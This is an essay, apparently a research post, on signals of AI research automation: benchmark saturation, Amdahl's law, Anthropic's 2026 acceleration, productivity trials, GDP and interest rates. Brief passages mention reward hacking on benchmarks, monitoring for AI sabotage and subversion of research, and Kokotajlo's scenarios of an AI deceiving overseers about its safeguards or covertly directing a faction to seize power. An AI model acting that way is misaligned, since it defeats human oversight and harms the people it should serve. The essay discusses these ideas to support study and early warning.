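A benchmark saturates when the best systems solve nearly all of it, and further progress then hardly changes the score. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that nobody can forecast benchmark scores for the AI of 2035, because tests hard enough to challenge it don't exist yet. Time horizons help by putting easy and hard tasks on one scale, but someone still has to write the hard tasks and pay people to do them.

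METR ran short of hard tasks in 2026. Its time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). In May, METR warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable, and it did not publish results on harder tasks until November. For about six months, the most widely followed measure of AI progress could not have clearly shown whether the best systems had a time horizon of 20 hours or 100. A sudden acceleration would push AI past the available tests even faster, so the measure is likely to fail when people most need it.

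Contamination can produce a false alarm, unlike saturation, which can hide a real sign. If a test's questions or answers appear in the text used to train a model, the model may remember the answers without being able to solve similar problems. To prevent this, METR keeps some of its tasks private and runs them only with providers that agree not to store the data. Its staff also look for "reward hacks", which can cause false alarms too because the AI gets a passing score without doing the task.

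### Benchmarks and real work

Benchmark tasks are also cleaner than real ones. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of the differences. A computer program can score every task, the AI never deals with other people or agents, and few tasks limit its resources or penalize a single mistake. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the time horizon about whether AI will replace office workers. This goes too far, because coding is a large part of AI research. But the objection is stronger for choosing research ideas, where nobody can score the result automatically.

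The 50% threshold is another source of doubt. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls it a low bar that doesn't measure reliable performance. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, all very short, and that a few faulty tasks could spoil the result. It expects higher thresholds to show a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

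Data from inside AI companies cast some doubt on this expectation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates the success rates of the company's agents on its own research tasks. The last two rows of the table apply METR's formula to those rates, using the middle of each range of task lengths.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
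| Implied 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2¼ hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

This calculation is rough because it extends the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes, and because the mix of tasks may have changed as researchers gave their agents harder work. Still, it suggests that the 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months while the 80% horizon hardly moved. Results also varied by type of work, with agents succeeding at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

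Naam gives similar figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He estimates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, and he thinks the gap is growing. The gap is smaller at the 50% threshold, where OpenAI's implied horizon of 2¼ hours is about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours. METR's engineers had already shown that people who know a project can be ten times as fast as newcomers.

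Reliability matters less when failures are easy to detect, because a company can run an agent several times and keep the attempt that passes its checks. Failures are easy to detect in much of AI research, so a feedback loop could start with systems that often fail. Repeated attempts are less useful when only an expert can tell a good result from a bad one, because the expert then has to read every attempt.

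METR's latest tests included work of this harder kind. Models had to design tests, which METR's staff did not find useful. They also had to score philosophical arguments, and Newsroom America reports that they did this worse than people. Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, but said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

One likely reason is how developers train models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply when nobody can define success precisely or when results take a long time to arrive, as they do when a researcher decides what to study next. Strong scores on checkable tasks may therefore be poor evidence of the judgement these other tasks require.

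AI's failures on open-ended tasks are only modest evidence that crunch time is far away, because AI could speed up research considerably while people still chose the questions and checked the conclusions. These failures are stronger evidence against full automation, since a company that dismissed its researchers would have nobody left to make these judgements.

### Ranking without measuring distance

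Benchmarks would have another problem even if they were realistic. *General capability* (Lewis 2026) argues that they can show which of two models is better but not by how much. To say that AI progress is accelerating, we need a scale whose units each represent the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius represents the same rise in temperature. Test scores are not such a scale. If one pupil gets six out of ten in a maths test and another gets four, the first is probably better at maths, but the scores do not mean that she is 50% better.

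Combining many tests does not solve the problem. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, combines benchmarks into one scale called the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on a benchmark equals σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve. It then finds the values that best fit all the scores. If α is 1, a score of 50% means that the model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, and a score of 88% means that it is two units higher. But the size of these units depends on the choice of curve, since a different S-shaped curve could fit the scores as well and keep much the same ranking while changing the distances between models.

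Lewis argues that time horizons don't avoid this problem, because although hours are real units, an hour of human work is not a fixed amount of AI capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the horizon, that single update would have been a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. He suggests that the time people need grows exponentially with the difficulty of a task, so steady improvement in AI would produce exponential growth in the horizon. On METR's tasks, each extra 6% in the total score corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon, so progress that looks steady when measured by score looks exponential when measured by horizon.

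Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones are hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. An apparent burst of progress could partly reflect the length of tasks that AI systems had reached.

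A tripwire is a threshold fixed in advance that is meant to trigger a set response. If the threshold is "accelerating capability", whether AI has crossed it depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. A better tripwire would specify a piece of work, such as a month-long research project that AI completes to a set standard without help. Whether AI had crossed that threshold would not depend on the scale used for capability, although forecasting when it would do so would still require extrapolating.

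### What imperfect tests can still show

Even Lewis accepts that a model with a higher score is probably the better one, if the test is related to the skill in question. Trends can also hold despite large errors in individual measurements. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human timings. A systematic error in those timings could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

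Multiplying every horizon by the same number moves the whole trend up or down without changing its slope. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 2.3-fold error in the horizons shifts the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by only about four months. A tenfold gap between horizons on benchmark tasks and on real work would shift it by a year. A year's error would be serious for someone who needs to act within months, but minor for someone deciding whether to begin a five-year programme.

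This defence works only if the error stays constant. If the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing, as Naam believes, the trend will make crunch time seem closer than it is. The doubling time itself could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that ErnestScribbler identified and the available data could not rule out. Repeated measurements of real work would help with both problems. OpenAI's figures are an early example, though they cover only one company.

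Benchmarks are most informative when scores are low. A system that cannot finish a well-defined one-hour programming task is very unlikely to be able to run a research project, so in early 2025 METR's results were good evidence that AI could not yet replace researchers. METR's results are much weaker evidence of this now. According to Kinniment and colleagues, public models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. The remaining evidence against full automation comes mostly from work that needs judgement, where tests are slow, small and expensive to grade.

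## How would AI speeding up AI research show itself?

Evidence of AI R&D automation can also come from AI companies' own work, where AI systems already do many tasks that no benchmark covers. Automation should first raise the share of research tasks that AI does. Researchers should then get more done, and eventually AI systems should improve faster. Uplift is how much faster or better people work with AI than without it. Acceleration is the increase in the speed of AI progress itself, and it is usually much smaller than uplift.

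In autumn 2026, for example, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving only about twice as fast as a year earlier. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports both figures. Both estimates could be roughly right, because AI does not speed up everything that progress depends on.

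### Amdahl's law and the supply of chips

If AI makes a share f of the work s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project becomes 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s) times faster. The computer scientist Gene Amdahl put forward this rule in 1967 for computers with several processors. Suppose a project takes 100 hours and AI makes 60% of the work ten times faster. Those 60 hours shrink to 6 and the other 40 stay, so the project takes 46 hours, about 2.2 times faster. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project would be only 2.5 times faster.

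| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Overall speed-up if AI is 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 |

When AI is very fast, most of the gain comes from automating the last few per cent of the work. Steady automation could therefore speed up research only modestly for years and then greatly within months. The share of tasks that AI does would give an earlier warning than the speed of progress, as long as someone tracks which tasks remain.

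Amdahl's law assumes that the mix of tasks stays the same. Toner and colleagues describe an alternative, the "expanding pie", in which researchers keep finding that progress needs new contributions that AI cannot yet make. In that case, AI research might speed up a lot while people remained central to it, and full automation would probably be further away than the share of automated tasks suggests.

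A shortage of chips for experiments can also hold back progress, even when AI does all the thinking. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research organisation Redwood Research. In this model, the speed of software progress (better algorithms and training methods) is proportional to (labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45, where R&D compute is the computing power a company uses for experiments. Ten times as much labour makes software progress about 3.5 times faster if R&D compute stays the same, and ten times faster if R&D compute also grows tenfold.

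In this model, extra labour can partly make up for a shortage of chips, for instance through more careful planning of each experiment. If instead every idea needed a fixed amount of computing power, extra labour would achieve nothing once all the chips were in use.

AI could ease this limit by choosing better experiments. If that let a company learn as much as before from half the R&D compute, it would be like doubling the compute. Greenblatt's formula implies that software progress would then be about 37% faster.

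Choosing experiments well takes judgement, which current models may lack. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude models match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but remain much weaker at choosing goals.

### What to measure

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics. Ten of them track how far automation has gone or how fast AI is improving:

| Metric | Possible sign of automation | Main weakness |
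|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tasks | AI completes more of them | Most existing tests cover only software engineering |
| Trials of people, AI and mixed teams | AI alone does better than people or mixed teams | Trials are expensive, and results depend on the people's skill |
| Staff surveys | Researchers report larger gains | People may misjudge their own productivity |
| Researchers' time, logged by software | They spend less time on their own coding and more on directing AI | Time spent is a poor measure of output, and logging raises privacy concerns |
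| AI's part in major decisions | Managers adopt AI proposals almost unchanged | Staff may understate AI's influence |
| Lists of what AI may do without approval | AI may take significant actions alone | Permission is different from actual use |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Teams shrink, or the gap between researchers widens | Funding and strategy also affect hiring |
| Use of computing power | More of it goes to running AI inside the company | Companies would first have to classify their computing jobs |
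| Computing as a share of R&D spending | The share rises | It also rises if chips become more expensive |
| Compute efficiency | The same test score takes less computing power | The figure does not reveal the cause |

Compute efficiency measures progress most directly. If a company halves the computing power needed for a given score one year, then cuts it by another three quarters the next, its progress is accelerating. But the gain might come from better data or larger training runs, so we also need metrics on how researchers work.

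The other four metrics concern people's control over the research. Companies would test how often their safeguards catch an AI system told to sabotage experiments, and how prone their models are to misbehave. They would also record defects in AI-generated work and any real attempts by AI to subvert the research. These metrics matter for crunch time because the point of no return may come when people can no longer overrule AI systems. Chan and colleagues would be especially concerned if AI took part in more high-stakes decisions while the defects in its work increased.

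Toner and colleagues divide the signs into leading and trailing ones. Benchmarks can be leading signs because a system must be able to do a task before anyone relies on it. Changes inside companies often come later, but they reflect real use. Their report arranges AI research tasks as a ladder with four rungs: engineering, running experiments, proposing experiments, and setting a research strategy. When they wrote it, they knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs. They suggest timing how long AI takes to climb each rung, since there may be little evidence about the top one until shortly before full automation.

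Total employment at AI companies is a poor early warning sign of research automation. Chan and colleagues point out that human researchers may become more valuable until shortly before full automation, so companies might hire more of them. Toner and colleagues warn that if automation then moves quickly, AI could sideline people before hiring and firing patterns change. The mix of jobs might be more informative than the total. A company that stops hiring junior engineers but keeps hiring scientists probably expects to automate engineering first.

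Toner and colleagues also suggest asking what fraction of improvements an AI system would deserve first authorship for, and how much computing power goes to experiments that AI designed. A company that trusts AI's judgement will let it use expensive computing time.

Cotra prefers to measure the share of code changes that AI both writes and reviews, which companies can calculate from records they already keep. The share that AI writes is less informative. Chan and colleagues cite Alphabet's 2026 figure that AI generates half of Google's new code, but people may still check every line, and under Amdahl's law that checking limits the overall speed-up. When AI also reviews the code, the process no longer takes human time.

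The share of code changes made without human review could still give a false alarm if a company skips review because it is in a hurry or because the code hardly matters. According to a study summarised in METR's *Notes*, the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code changes by recent AI agents, even though those changes had passed automated tests. A rising share of changes without human review is much stronger evidence of automation if the number of defects stays low.

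### Milestones that AI researchers named

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked researchers what they would look for. They interviewed 25 people for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits. Milestones came up in 22 of the interviews:

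- Coding ability came up eight times. One professor suggested 10,000 lines of entirely correct code, enough to rewrite most of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Others mentioned longer time horizons, such as 40 hours.
- First demonstrations of independent research came up five times. Examples were success in mathematics competitions, discovery of a new algorithm, and AI that trains a model by itself.
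- Growth in productivity came up three times. Some interviewees would recognise automation when companies no longer needed researchers.
- Uplift also came up three times. One interviewee would look for a tenfold uplift for AI researchers.
- Two people named a decision by AI companies to keep their best models for their own research.

One company researcher added the loss of any ability to understand how a model works.

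Several of these signs have since appeared, at least in part. AI has proved open mathematical conjectures, the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours, and Anthropic's staff report more than a tenfold uplift. People still run the research, however, so the milestones seem more useful for showing that automation is under way than for estimating when it will be complete.

Most of the company researchers saw a fairly clear path to automation through gradual improvement. Academics more often expected major obstacles. One PhD student doubted that language models could come up with ideas that change a whole field, partly because nobody can recognise such ideas in advance. Fifteen interviewees distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and many of them expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones.

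Field and colleagues report several explanations for the split. Company researchers have watched predictions of failure turn out wrong, while academics remember decades of broken promises about AI and may risk their reputations by discussing an intelligence explosion. People who already expect rapid progress are also more likely to join AI companies, which have a financial interest in exaggerating that progress. Company researchers see new models first, so their early observations are useful, but their general optimism deserves less weight.

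The counts don't reliably show how common each view is in the field. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and some came through personal recommendations. One person identified the themes, and an AI model sorted some of the views into categories. The question was open-ended, so an interviewee who mentioned coding might also have accepted a tenfold uplift as a sign.

### How much faster do people work?

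Direct experience can mislead people about their own productivity. The best-known example is METR's early 2025 trial, described by Becker, Rush and colleagues in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. METR recruited 16 programmers, who had worked on their software projects for about five years on average, and had them list 246 real tasks. For each task, METR decided at random whether the programmer could use AI tools.

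In one trial, programmers predicted that AI would cut their working time by 24%. It increased the time by 19%, yet afterward they still believed that AI had saved them 20%. The programmers were experts working on large, familiar projects with tools from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current AI. Their mistaken belief matters more for detection, because a company that relied on its staff's impressions could have reported an acceleration when work was getting slower.

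METR started a larger trial later in 2025. In its February 2026 update, METR reported that returning programmers took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less. Both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR considered them unreliable, and probably too low, for several reasons:

- Some programmers refused to take part if they had to do half their tasks without AI. Others left out tasks that they did not want to do by hand. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.
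- METR paid less than in the first trial, which made it harder to persuade people to work without AI.
- Records of working time became unreliable when programmers ran several AI agents at once.

The more useful AI becomes, the harder it is to find people who will work without it. Randomised trials may therefore stop working well just when uplift becomes large, unless researchers design them for this problem. METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay.

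Surveys are easier to run, but the results depend heavily on the question. In a May 2026 survey, METR asked separately how much AI increased the speed and the value of people's work. The median answer for speed was 3 times, but the estimates for value were only 1.4 to 2 times. People often use AI for extra tasks that were previously not worth doing, which raises the amount of work much more than its value. METR thinks value is closer to what matters for AI progress, though people find it harder to judge.

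Counting output avoids relying on impressions. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors added eight times as much code per day to its shared software as before AI. In a METR research note (2026), the researcher Thomas Kwa tried to work out what this implied. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and every piece of code required a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding could at most double the amount of code, because the other work would take as long as before. An eightfold rise suggests that researchers can replace some of the other work with code, for instance by trying out several ideas instead of debating them.

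Using standard economic assumptions, Kwa concluded that the uplift for individual researchers was above two. For example, if research output is proportional to the square root of code times other work, eight times as much code yields 2.8 times as much research. When Kwa assumed that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, he found an uplift of about 2.3 to 2.7.

All this depends on whether the new code is as useful as the old. AI might write more than twice as much code to do the same thing. Researchers might also produce large amounts of code worth only 5% to 20% as much as ordinary code, or write some code just for fun. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him. One reader of the LessWrong version said his team could now test more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before. Anthropic could settle some of this by measuring how much of the added code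 it uses.

Even with an uplift above two, overall progress could speed up by much less, because faster researchers still have to wait for computing power. When Anthropic released its model Mythos, it put the uplift for its R&D as a whole "well short of" two.

### Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic's assessments of its own acceleration changed considerably during 2026. In its February risk report, the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It based this partly on a survey of staff who used Opus 4.6.

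METR reviewed the argument and found the evidence inadequate. The survey had too few participants, its answer options were too coarse, and the framing of its questions could have influenced the answers. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR objected more broadly that the report overlooked how AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. A model can make staff's research much faster even when they truthfully report that it could not replace them.

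METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and the absence of any reported automation supported that conclusion. It recommended larger surveys, more detailed answer options and additional indicators that would respond earlier. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic had also relied on internal tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration, neither of which was public.

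By August, Anthropic was saying publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version of the report, where Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before.

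In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of a catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also thought the public version understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, so "about two" would have been more accurate than "less than two".

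METR published a separate, much more detailed investigation in November. A small team worked with Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and saw test results for unreleased models, as well as data on computing power, staff numbers, algorithmic efficiency and the use of AI agents. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

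The published estimates vary with the method:

| Basis of the estimate | Speed of progress compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's capability index, including new unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without the newest unreleased models | About 1.7 times |
| Various ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other companies' models | 1.4 times |
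| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports the ranges across methods and the result with other companies' models. Anthropic's index is its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a point on its scale, too, may not represent a fixed amount of capability. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) lists two further reservations from METR: the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The estimate could also prove too low if AI takes over more research tasks and speeds up progress further.

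Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who saw only the public models could attribute the rise to a single jump with Mythos, followed by progress at the old rate. The company's newer, unreleased models make that explanation much less plausible. He adds that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. People who follow AI closely had therefore underestimated how far the company had gone.

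### Was AI the cause?

METR then had to separate the effect of AI from other causes. It first used Anthropic's figures to check whether faster growth in training computing power explained the faster progress, and was confident that it did not. It also examined staff numbers, the computing power available for experiments, records of which employees had contributed to which advances, and the history of improvements in algorithms. Interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress.

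METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other causes had played a large part when progress first sped up in late 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how METR reached the 80%. The published surveys add little, because employees gave their 12-fold estimate in informal Slack polls, which METR considered very weak evidence.

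Tadepalli accepts that Anthropic has accelerated but disputes the 80%. If AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more compute to test their additional ideas. Faster growth in R&D compute would then explain part of the acceleration, even if training compute stayed on its old trend. Using Greenblatt's model, Tadepalli puts AI's share below 50%, and he argues that the main result does not depend on that formula.

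Part of this dispute is about how to divide the credit between AI and the additional chips. If Anthropic bought the chips because AI had made them more valuable, AI indirectly caused their contribution too. The distinction still matters for forecasts, because a company can run better AI on its existing chips immediately, but new chips take time to obtain.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the doubling to the uplift that researchers must have received:

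1. AI capability depends on software and on computing power for training. If the computing power grows no faster than before, software progress has to become perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. She uses a range of 2 to 3 because both the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.
2. Software progress depends on labour and experiments. If both matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, which means 4 to 9 times.
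3. Faster progress uses up the easiest improvements sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra thinks the uplift needed by now might be about ten.

That is close to the 12-fold uplift Anthropic's staff reported, and it explains how an uplift that large could come with only a doubling in the pace of progress. But the agreement is weak confirmation, since the polls were informal and Cotra says her figure could be much too high or too low. Her second step also assumes that computing power for experiments has followed its usual trend. If Anthropic had twice as much computing power as the trend implied, software progress 2.5 times as fast would require only about three times as much labour, rather than six.

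METR reports that Anthropic's staff still use AI mainly as an assistant, although there are signs that it will soon contribute more on its own. This is some way short of the near-full automation that Cotra treats as the possible start of crunch time, but it suggests that a feedback loop may have begun. Anthropic said in a securities filing in early November that it might soon meet its own threshold for acceleration due to AI, and Cotra concluded from METR's findings that the company had already crossed it.

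If AI labour is the main cause, better models should speed up the development of their successors. Cotra calculates that a simple extrapolation would then lead to superintelligence within a year. If R&D compute is a major cause, the pace depends more on how quickly Anthropic can obtain chips. Tadepalli sees this as a reason to regulate R&D compute. METR found no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would seriously limit progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and its view of these limits changed several times during the investigation. An evaluator with similar access could check whether progress kept accelerating while R&D compute grew at its usual rate. If progress did keep accelerating, additional chips could not be the main explanation.

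## Do growth, jobs and markets give early warning?

Outsiders cannot check most of METR's evidence about Anthropic, but economic statistics are public, and governments and investors already follow them. Changes in growth, employment or asset prices might show that AI is about to transform society. But most of these figures measure AI's effects on a whole economy, and the time for important decisions could pass before those effects are large.

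### Can the point of no return come before growth?

Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, argues that people could lose their influence over the outcome years before AI noticeably raises gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces. Faster growth and the point of no return would both result from advances in AI. But they might require different abilities, and they might follow those abilities after different delays, so there is little reason to expect them together. He gives several ways in which the point of no return could come first:

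- Faster growth requires AI cheap enough to replace many workers. A single system that costs a million dollars a day to run might be enough to direct a political faction from behind the scenes.
- New products need testing and factories, and established firms defend their markets. A takeover can be quicker. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.
- An AI system with harmful goals might only have to persuade the people in charge that its safeguards work and that its critics are paranoid.
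- Rival governments might keep their best AI for themselves, so that it adds little to output.

He also points to European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. But world output was still on roughly the trend it had followed since antiquity, and its growth did not really pick up until about 1850. Anyone in Asia or Africa who had waited for that change as a warning would have been more than a century too late.

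Kokotajlo calls the analogy far from perfect and accepts that growth might speed up at the same time as the point of no return, or years before it. In the comments on *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, the forum version of the essay, he agreed that the GDP of the most advanced countries would be a better measure than world GDP, because growth would speed up there first. His argument shows that normal growth is poor evidence that there is still time, but it doesn't show that faster growth will come too late to serve as a warning.

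### The case for growth coming first

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects a more gradual transition. Kokotajlo's essay describes Christiano's definition of a "slow takeoff", in which world output doubles within four years before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the usual rate. Growth that fast would be obvious, and it would come before the most extreme changes.

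Tom Davidson's model in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* gives one reason to expect such a stage. Davidson's best guess is that training AGI would take 10,000 times as much "effective compute" (computing power, adjusted for better algorithms) as training AI that could readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks. If effective compute grew tenfold each year, AGI would arrive four years after the weaker systems, and businesses could use those systems in the meantime.

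One objection to Kokotajlo is that AI could be economically useful in many more ways than it could cause a point of no return, so some extra growth should come first. He replies that faster growth would require AI to automate an unusually large share of human tasks, perhaps 30%, and that AI that capable could probably also cause a point of no return. Neither side can measure this, and the disagreement depends largely on whether AI needs wide adoption before it can have decisive effects, as Narayanan and Kapoor's view of slow diffusion implies.

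Slow diffusion also makes GDP a slower indicator. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* discusses the claim that governments will keep AI from changing sectors such as housing and medicine. If they do, very capable AI could exist for years without making most people much richer. Growth of 19% would be convincing evidence that AI was transforming the economy, but 3% growth is compatible with almost any level of AI capability.

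### Nordhaus's six tests

The economist William Nordhaus looked for earlier signs of a coming acceleration in growth. His 2017 paper, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, defines a singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year. In his model, firms produce output from labour and rapidly improving "information capital", such as computers and software.

The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace one input with another. The elasticity is above one if firms use over 1% more computing per worker when the price of computing falls by 1% relative to wages. Information capital then makes up a growing part of production, and because it also helps to produce more information capital, growth keeps accelerating. If the elasticity is below one, the slow-growing supply of labour eventually limits growth, however good computers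 become.

Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed amount of labour, an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improved by 10% a year. Growth became explosive after about 70 years. He then tested whether the American economy was on such a path:

| What Nordhaus measured | Sign of a singularity | His result | Value of repeating the test now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour | Above one | Ambiguous, close to one | Low, because estimates are imprecise |
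| Productivity growth | Rises | Negative | Fairly high, though other causes could also raise it |
| Capital's share of income | Rises towards 100% | Weakly positive | Moderate, because it moves slowly |
| Capital relative to output | Rises ever faster | Negative | Low, because new data centres could raise it |
| Information capital as a share of all capital | Rises towards 100% | Weakly positive | Low, for the same reason |
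| Productivity growth outside the information industries | Rises, even if official figures miss improvements in computing | Negative | High, because it reflects the use of AI |

In the simulation, growth passed 20% when capital received about 80% of income. Capital's actual share was rising by about 0.47 percentage points a year, and at that rate it would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. The other weakly positive test implied a wait of more than a century. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum post about the version published in 2021, reports the same conclusion, that a singularity is not near.

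These dates extend slow trends from before modern language models, so they are weak evidence against a sudden change. The model may also omit routes to explosive growth. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes an economy where firms use the data they collect to automate more work. In this economy, data or capital alone produces only limited growth, but together they can produce runaway growth, even without the easy substitution that Nordhaus assumed. His first test could therefore be negative shortly before growth takes off.

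### Why interest rates might rise

Investors can change their expectations before output changes. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that real interest rates (interest rates after inflation) should rise if investors expect either explosive growth or human extinction. People have less reason to save if they expect to become much richer or die soon, so borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract savings.

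The simplest version of this argument is the Ramsey rule, r = ρ + g/σ, where r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption. The term ρ measures how strongly people prefer to consume now rather than later, and a risk of extinction increases it. The term σ measures how willing people are to shift consumption between years when interest rates change. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 1% a year implies a real interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% implies 31%.

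Actual rates should move much less, because investors are unsure whether and when explosive growth will come. In an earlier forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish estimated that a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043 would raise the 30-year real rate by 1.1 percentage points, a 45% chance by about 3 points, and a 50% chance within five years by 13 points.

Real rates have risen. The US government sells bonds whose payments follow inflation, so their yields directly measure the real rate. The 30-year yield was 1.6% at the end of 2022. Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) reports that it reached nearly 3% at an auction in August 2026, the highest since 2001. The ten-year yield was 2.903% in November 2026, about one percentage point higher than a year earlier, according to *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026).

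Even if AI caused the whole increase in the 30-year yield, Chow and colleagues' figures would imply only about a one-in-four chance of transformative AI by 2043. But the increase has other possible causes. Tipswatch mostly blames an inflation shock for the rise in 2026. Salkunrakentaja's *AI-buumi imee pääomaa velkamarkkinoilta* (2026) also mentions government deficits and borrowing by technology companies. By August 2026, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had sold almost $220 billion of bonds that year, about twice as much as in all of 2025. In *AI financing needs do not override cyclical drivers of yield* (2026), the investment company PIMCO says this borrowing puts slow upward pressure on yields but did not cause their recent rise.

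Interest rates can also give a false alarm. The ten-year real yield reached 4.41% in January 2000, during the internet boom (Real Investment Advice, *Three percent real TIPS yields boring but valuable*), but no explosive growth followed.

### Who buys the bonds, and what do they expect?

The Ramsey rule treats the whole economy as one typical person, but AI might enrich some people and impoverish others. Chow and colleagues think this matters little, because rich investors have the most influence on prices and growth of 30% would benefit almost everyone. But Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) summarises a model by Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, in which growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the interest rate on safe assets falls almost to zero. This could happen if AI enriched the owners of risky assets while the people who buy safe bonds expected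 to have less to spend.

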